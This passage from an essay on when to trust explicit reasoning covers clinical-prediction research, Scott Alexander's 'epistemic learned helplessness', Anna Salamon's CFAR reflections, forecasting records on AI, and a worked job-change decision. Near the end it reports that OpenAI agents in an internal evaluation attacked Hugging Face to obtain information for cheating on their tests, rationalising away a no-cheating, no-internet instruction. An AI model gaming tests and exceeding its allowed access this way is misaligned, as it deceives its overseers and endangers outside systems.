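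Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made this research famous, gave an example in which a simple argument predicts better than a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl still thought that if experts often claim a case is special, someone should count how often those claims are right. Salamon gives much the same advice about one's own reasoning, so the research on formulas supports her advice to study track records more than it supports trusting arguments.

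Recht reports that a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 48 predictions, largely agreed with Grove's. Newer reviews are more favorable to experts, at least in medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with models at predicting patients' outcomes. The studies allowed 124 direct comparisons of how well each separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

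| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | No clear difference | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The reviews used different standards for what counted as a clear difference, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the 2024 review, when one patient went on to have the outcome and another did not, the typical model gave the first patient the higher risk 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the typical doctor. The models' probabilities matched how often the outcome happened better than the doctors' did, but only four studies compared them on this. Sanders and colleagues likewise found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors (*A systematic review of studies comparing diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, 2015).

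These results fit the view of Kahneman and Klein, who count medicine as a field with fairly reliable cues. They thought formulas do much better than people mainly when the cues are weak, or when the task is so predictable that people do worse only because their attention lapses. But Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies they reviewed as at high risk of bias, so the near tie could easily be wrong in either direction.

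### Refusing to be persuaded

Salamon wants people to learn which arguments to trust. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who had supplied her ghost example under the name Yvain, argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019) that most people should start by refusing to be persuaded. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure, and Alexander recommends a version of it for people who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones.

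He learned it from books about ancient history. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East, seemed to him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians, who variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed to have proved the case, but their explanations contradicted one another.

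If someone finds four incompatible theories convincing, at least three of those convictions are wrong. Alexander concluded that on this subject his feeling of being convinced was no evidence, and that he should keep whatever view he had before. He had also found an easy way to test his own judgment on questions where nobody can look up the right answer. A person can read the best case for several incompatible views and see how many seem proven.

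Alexander applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and still trusts his own reasoning on most matters. On ancient history, he accepts what professors of archaeology say because he doesn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them. He also concedes that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously. People who do are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

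One problem with the policy is that it protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, and a believer who rejects all weird arguments will keep believing in it. Experts can also have bad arguments. A law student commenting on the repost had been researching the history of eugenics, and found that nearly everyone who promoted compulsory sterilization had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the US Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a Catholic whom the student thought wrong about everything else, and he gave no reasons. Alexander's advice conflicts with itself in a case like this, because distrusting clever arguments and deferring to prestigious people would lead a layperson to opposite conclusions.

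People can also apply the policy too widely. Being fooled about the Bronze Age is no reason to stop judging a plumber's estimate or a problem in one's own profession. People who stop evaluating arguments altogether also miss the practice that Salamon thinks would make them better at it.

David Gerard, the commenter who lost a year to the multi-level marketing company Omegatrend, an Amway offshoot, held a view closer to Alexander's. He found Salamon's post much too dismissive of the danger Goetz had described, that people suddenly act on ideas their neighbors only profess. Gerard wrote that everyone thinks it will never happen to them, and that being able to list your biases doesn't make you immune. He compared multi-level marketing companies to predators that have evolved to catch exactly the people who feel safe.

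Salamon's first habit could have helped, since it would have meant asking how earlier recruits had fared and how often the friends who objected had been right before. But people have to do that checking when they are already half convinced and least inclined to bother. Alexander's refusal is easier to stick to because it requires no investigation.

Gerard's exit gives Alexander's rule less support, because he left after being persuaded. In 1993 an analogy in a book by Florence Littauer finally convinced him. The company recommended her work, and Gerard suspects that the same warning might have had less effect from an outsider. Refusing to be persuaded works best before joining anything, because a person who has already accepted a bad idea can use Alexander's rule to ignore everyone who argues against that idea.

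### Reasons that come after the decision

Salamon tells people to ask themselves what their gut feelings are based on. But by her own account, people mostly make up their reasons after they act, and they can easily do the same when they question a hunch. Checking a made-up reason tests something that had little to do with the judgment. For example, someone who has already decided to leave a job may offer a careful argument about pay, lose the argument, and leave anyway.

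People may give up a correct intuition when they can't defend it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by discussing particular cases with them in detail. Some of these signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Suppose a doctor had demanded a reason on the spot, and a nurse had said that the baby looked pale. If the doctor then showed that the baby's color was normal, the nurse might have abandoned a correct judgment because of a bad explanation.

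The nurse would do better to say that she can't explain the feeling, but that she has looked after several hundred newborns and such feelings have usually been right. The doctor can then weigh her track record. Salamon's question about what someone with a hunch expects to happen is likewise more useful than her question about why, because people will find out whether the prediction was right but may never find out whether the explanation was.

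### Groups that acted on unusual arguments

Many of Salamon's first readers belonged to what people now call the rationalist community, which grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think. The community's later history provides some evidence about the danger. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, community member Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that came to hold very strange beliefs. Two of these groups ended up dealing with what they took to be demons.

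Brennan finds that rationalist groups tend to work well when their activities involve contact with the real world, such as learning to program, writing papers for the public, or building a giant dome in the desert. They tend to go wrong when members spend their time in very long conversations about psychology and their relationships with each other. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this. A programmer finds out within seconds that a program doesn't run, but a theory about another member's hidden motives may never be clearly tested, and the people best placed to dispute it may all share the same assumptions.

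Half a dozen groups are too few to estimate how risky it is to take unusual arguments seriously, especially without a count of similar groups that did so and came to no harm. It is also unclear whether the groups' talk about themselves caused the trouble, since a group already breaking up has more reason to talk about itself.

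## Whether to act on abstract arguments about AI risk

An early commenter on *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* had suspected that the Singularity Institute, Salamon's employer, was worried about an intelligence explosion because of bad explicit reasoning. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems until they far surpassed people. The commenter wrote that the post did "a fair amount to assuage my concerns" because it suggested that some of the institute's staff were on guard against that kind of mistake.

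"Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy" should have reassured readers less than it did. The post contains no argument about AI, and Salamon could have written it whether or not her fears about AI were sound. Her care makes her more likely to catch a mistake, but only where she has some way to check for it. A careful accountant finds errors because the columns have to balance, and in 2010 nobody had a comparable check on the argument for an intelligence explosion. Over the next ten years, however, Salamon could observe how the argument affected people who came to believe it.

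### What happened to people who took the argument seriously

From 2012 Salamon worked at, and often led, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. Most of its donations came from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for AI safety work. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she writes that over 12 years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take seriously the idea that superhuman AI might transform or end the world. She guesses that this often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does.

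Some of them agonized over whether they could still buy a hot cocoa. Others went to the beach because a to-do list told them to rest, and wondered why their friends kept making "meaningless mouth-noises." People stopped learning mathematics or history for fun, or lost interest in their jobs and their partners' lives. Some asked whether honesty still mattered with so much at stake. Others picked a more or less random person at an AI safety organization and assumed that person knew better than they did what they should do with their careers.

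Salamon compares them to new atheists who are briefly unsure whether to get out of bed or care about their friends, because the reasons they grew up with all involved God. Good reasons remain, but finding them takes work. Honesty, for example, matters even more when the stakes are high, though someone who learned it as everyday good manners may not see why.

Salamon thinks that treating AI risk as an intellectual exercise helps some people but is not enough as a precaution. Many who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears or showed other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. She also thinks researchers do better work when they can picture a problem concretely. The physicist Richard Feynman wanted students who learned the phrase "materials with an index of refraction" to think of water. This second reason applies only to researchers, since a donor or voter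 can judge the argument without picturing the problem concretely.

Salamon also came to worry about her own teaching. People arrive at a workshop with ordinary habits, which she calls the epistemic immune system, that protect them from nonsense beliefs and rash acts. They dismiss ideas that sound absurd, and they say "I don't know" when they lack respectable evidence. They also compartmentalize, holding a belief without letting it affect their other beliefs or their actions. These habits get in the way of thinking about AI risk, so a teacher who keeps adjusting a lesson until students can think about it will tend to weaken them. The students may end up with a true belief about AI risk but less protection against false beliefs in general.

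As a math tutor, Salamon once found that she had unconsciously learned to cue her students to act as if they understood her. She calls this a reality-masking puzzle, a problem that people get better at by hiding something from themselves. Workshop staff could easily make the same mistake, because they saw whether a guest came to take AI seriously that week but not what else the guest would believe three years later.

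In 2010 Salamon advised readers to consider the evidence against a gut feeling and see whether the feeling changed. CFAR taught people to question their tastes in much the same way, and she found that they became more willing to ignore disgust. In a comment on the 2020 essay, she discussed someone whose unease stops them from following a strange line of reasoning. Removing the unease lets the person reason freely, but the unease may have been warranted, and she did not know what helping such a person would mean. Ostrich Theory raises the same problem, and she was less sure of the answer than she had been in 2010.

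Salamon's evidence is her impressions, mostly of people she met through her work. She gives no count of how many suffered and no comparison group. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer who had gone through most of these disruptions, doubted that they could happen to just anyone. Sotala traced them to an older sense of guilt and worthlessness. Friends' suicidal crises had set off exactly the same thoughts about having no right to rest, and the trouble fully lifted only once Sotala dealt with the guilt and worthlessness. Sotala also suspected that people with such feelings are especially drawn to a system that promises correct rules for thinking and acting.

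Another commenter, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the experience was closer to conversion than to loss of faith. Someone who has just found an overwhelmingly important cause might well give up cocoa for it, whereas someone who stops believing in God has no obvious reason to. If this is right, converts need to hear that there are limits to what they should give up for the cause, as well as why ordinary life still has value.

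Ben Pace answered that losing faith in civilization's ability to handle its problems does feel like losing a religion. As a student, Pace avoided people who did not care about the end of the world and used to start meetings with friends by ranking 10 or 15 possible topics by usefulness. Pace called these problems transitional and the whole process "totally worth it." They eased as Pace became more confident in thinking independently and found work that did not depend on university grades. Pace's account is good evidence that people can get over such problems, but those who left the community in distress were less likely to comment.

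A fourth reader, rosehadshar, had lost an argument about charity and dutifully taken a job she disliked. She had not realized she could say that she was still unhappy with the conclusion, could not explain why, and would not change her mind yet. Reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* finally got her out.

### Salamon's view in 2025

By 2025 Salamon wanted people to rely much less on calculating consequences. In *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), she argues that when people try to improve large human affairs by direct calculation, the effects are too tangled to predict. She argues that they do better with ethical heuristics such as "tell the truth" or "don't drink and drive," which experience has tested and which keep one person's plans from interfering with another's. The example she cares about most is AI risk, where efforts to reduce the danger seem to her to have "backfired fairly often."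 She does not list cases there, but elsewhere she mentions the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies." For example, someone who hears a warning that AI will be enormously powerful might decide to build it.

She then proposes a heuristic for AI: if most experts think something has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, companies probably should not be allowed to build it. She finds it surprisingly hard to feel the full force of this, and thinks this is because it conflicts with other good rules. People should not give governments control over technology and research, since that could lead to tyranny. They should also support progress and seriously consider anything that might save billions of lives. Simply overriding these rules would make tyranny more likely, turn people who fear it against AI safety, and give a pretext to officials who want power for other reasons.

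Her solution is to look for "bridging" heuristics, which settle when each rule applies. Jewish law, for example, says that a person should break the Sabbath to save a life. For AI, she praises a 2022 essay in which Katja Grace explained how someone could want to slow AI down while still opposing violence and totalitarianism.

A reader objected that the examples do not show that good heuristics made the difference. Societies acted on cigarettes, leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals only after enormous visible damage. The reader blamed the delays on differences of opinion, the lack of undeniable evidence, and the political advantage that a few profiting companies have over a public whose members each lose a little. Salamon conceded that she should not have written as if consensus were likely, but replied that even individuals hesitate to speak up for the AI rule, which she did not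 remember happening with ozone. The objection still holds against her general claim, because Mothers Against Drunk Driving, one of her main examples of success, had accident statistics to point to.

Her AI rule also requires someone to estimate what most experts believe, which is the kind of estimate that heuristics are supposed to replace. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That figure does not show that the rule applies, because the rule concerns AI killing everyone, a much more extreme outcome.

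Salamon restarted CFAR's workshops in 2025 under a stricter principle: "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring" (*What's going on at CFAR?*, 2025). She calls this an attempt to state the main thing she changed her mind about in 2020. In CFAR's earlier years, many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and she was frightened about AI all the time. Now she wants staff to be no worse off in the short and medium run, without counting on unseen benefits after advanced AI arrives. She accepts occasional experiments that hurt if people learn from them. If CFAR can't keep to the principle, she plans to close it.

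In Salamon's chess example, a player who makes the moves that look good to her will see exactly how each one fails, whereas a player who copies a friend's moves learns little, because the reasoning that failed wasn't hers. Salamon also fears that people who get used to making sacrifices on someone else's word, for a distant benefit, will be easy for a cult leader to exploit.

The principle suits a workshop, but applying it to every decision would rule out some sensible ones. For example, a town has to build a sea wall before a flood can show whether the forecast was right, though it can test the concrete and measure whether the sea is rising.

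### Who has been right about AI

Salamon's 2010 test was to ask how often a way of judging has been right. Forecasters' records now make it possible to apply that test to part of the argument about AI. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) to estimate threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, checked the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by then. Four concerned AI results that surprised nearly everyone:

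| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

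These four tests would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but one fact, that language models improved faster than expected, largely explains all four. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underrate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend.

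The superforecasters had made this mistake before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin in contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, and they kept doing so in the second year, after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

People who worried early about AI can claim a larger success. By 2015, before OpenAI existed, a small community was already choosing careers on the assumption that AI would transform the world, while most businesses, governments and computer scientists were not preparing for this. One argument is that because the community was right about something so important, outsiders should take its other strange predictions seriously too.

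One weakness of this argument is that many small groups make bold predictions, and people remember the group that turned out to be right. Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who made such forecasts for 2025, many of whom expected powerful AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. That is a good record, with errors in both directions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI could handle looked too cautious by early March.

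All of this concerns how capable AI becomes. An argument for catastrophe also needs to show that people will fail to control capable AI and will not recover in time. In Carlsmith's six-premise version, AI progress is mostly evidence about the first premise, so someone who predicted every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about the other five.

In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, compared with the experts' 12%. If the more accurate forecasters had all leaned one way, that would have been some reason to lean that way too. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use these forecasters' scores to decide whose estimate to trust, and the finding does not show that catastrophe is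 unlikely.

Forecasters now agree more about smaller disasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Events on that scale could give later forecasters a track record on harm, though most would fall far short of ending humanity.

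### What people can now observe

In 2010, the claim that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend rested almost entirely on argument. In the summer of 2026, people had an incident to examine when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents successfully attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The newsletter Platformer reports that OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to information about the attack, and that they published a 91-page account. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes the agents as trying to steal information to cheat on their tests. Its writer felt "visibly shaken" on hearing the news, though the attack did not harm anyone.

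The clearest account of such a change is *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a forum post by someone who already worked for an AI safety organization. In 2022 the writer had found a list of reasons for doom intellectually convincing, but it "didn't feel that real" and had little effect. While helping to make a video about a book on AI extinction, the writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI might try to escape from a lab during an evaluation. After the attack, the writer came to think that serious loss of control was the default outcome unless society responded, but still thought it more likely than not that society would change course.

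Here near mode is coming to agree with far mode. The gut feeling amounted to a prediction that nothing like this attack would happen, because nothing like it ever had. That prediction was wrong, so the feeling should change. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the attack was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Someone who began at 10% should move to 25% if the attack was three times as likely, and to 50% only if it was nine times as likely. Someone who had fully expected incidents like this should move much less. The writer admits to judging largely by "vibes" and wrote the post partly to reason the matter out, which is roughly what Salamon's fourth habit recommends.

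The evidence is mixed. The forum writer was struck that one of OpenAI's agents had explained away an instruction not to cheat or use the internet, and Flourish mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. But the forum writer also finds that publicly released models almost always do what users and companies want, while suspecting that this good behavior is superficial. People also disagree about how well OpenAI responded. Platformer points out that the company didn't have to publish so much detail, whereas the forum writer believes it discloses problems only when outsiders force it to. So the attack is fairly good evidence that AI agents will sometimes ignore their instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of more capable ones.

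### Leaving a job for AI safety work

Suppose a software engineer maintains billing systems for a group of hospitals. She has followed the arguments about AI for years and read about the Hugging Face attack last month. A small AI safety organization has just offered her a job at two-thirds of her current salary.

To apply Salamon's first habit, she would talk to people who have already made the same move and ask what they do all day and what has come of it. The organization will introduce her to people who stayed, so she herself will have to find the ones who left. If her sister thinks the plan is a mistake but can't say why, she can consider whether her sister's earlier misgivings proved right.

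The second habit is to plan for error. Her case for going depends on AI being a serious danger, on this organization's work reducing that danger, and on her doing the job better than whoever they would hire instead. If she gives these claims probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 10%. The move could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as teaching her something she can use elsewhere. She can protect herself by keeping some savings and asking to work on computer security, which hospitals also need.

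Her third check is on timing. If she would have turned the offer down before the attack, she should work out how much the attack ought to have changed her mind, and wait a few weeks to see whether her resolve lasts. For the fourth, she can picture an ordinary workday in the new job. If she sees herself staring at papers she doesn't understand, she can read some this weekend to test whether that's likely.

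The fifth habit concerns what she wants. She likes fixing things that people use, and she coaches a soccer team on Thursdays. A plan that required her to stop caring about both would make her one of the people Salamon worried about in 2020.

She still needs to know how bad a mistake would be. Suppose she gives herself a 40% chance of doing well. On her own scale, success is worth 50 points, staying in her job is worth 0, and failure is worth −60 if she can't get her old job back. Resigning then averages 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 60, or −16 points. Taking a year's leave might reduce the loss from failure to 20 points. She could also try the work for three months, at a loss of 5 points, before deciding whether to resign for good.

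| Choice | Average result in points |
|---|---|
| Resign now, with no way back | −16 |
| Take a year's leave, with her old job waiting | +8 |
| Trial that always shows whether she would do well | +15 |
| Trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time | +4 |
| Trial that tells her nothing, after which she stays | −5 |

Her belief about AI is the same in every row. The answer depends on whether she can go back and how much she will learn.

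She may object that 50 points is far too low for work that could help save billions of lives. If success is worth 5,000 points, resigning at once averages nearly +2,000. But with stakes that large, she also has to count the chance that the work backfires. A 22% chance of gaining 5,000 points and an 18% chance of losing 5,000 average to +200. If the true chances are 19% and 21%, the average is −100, and no trial could detect a difference that small.

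She can learn from the trial whether she is good at the work and whether her colleagues notice and admit their mistakes, so she has good reason to take three months' leave for it. If the organization instead asked her to resign this week, put her savings into the project and stop seeing friends who disagreed, she should refuse, even if she thought catastrophe quite likely.
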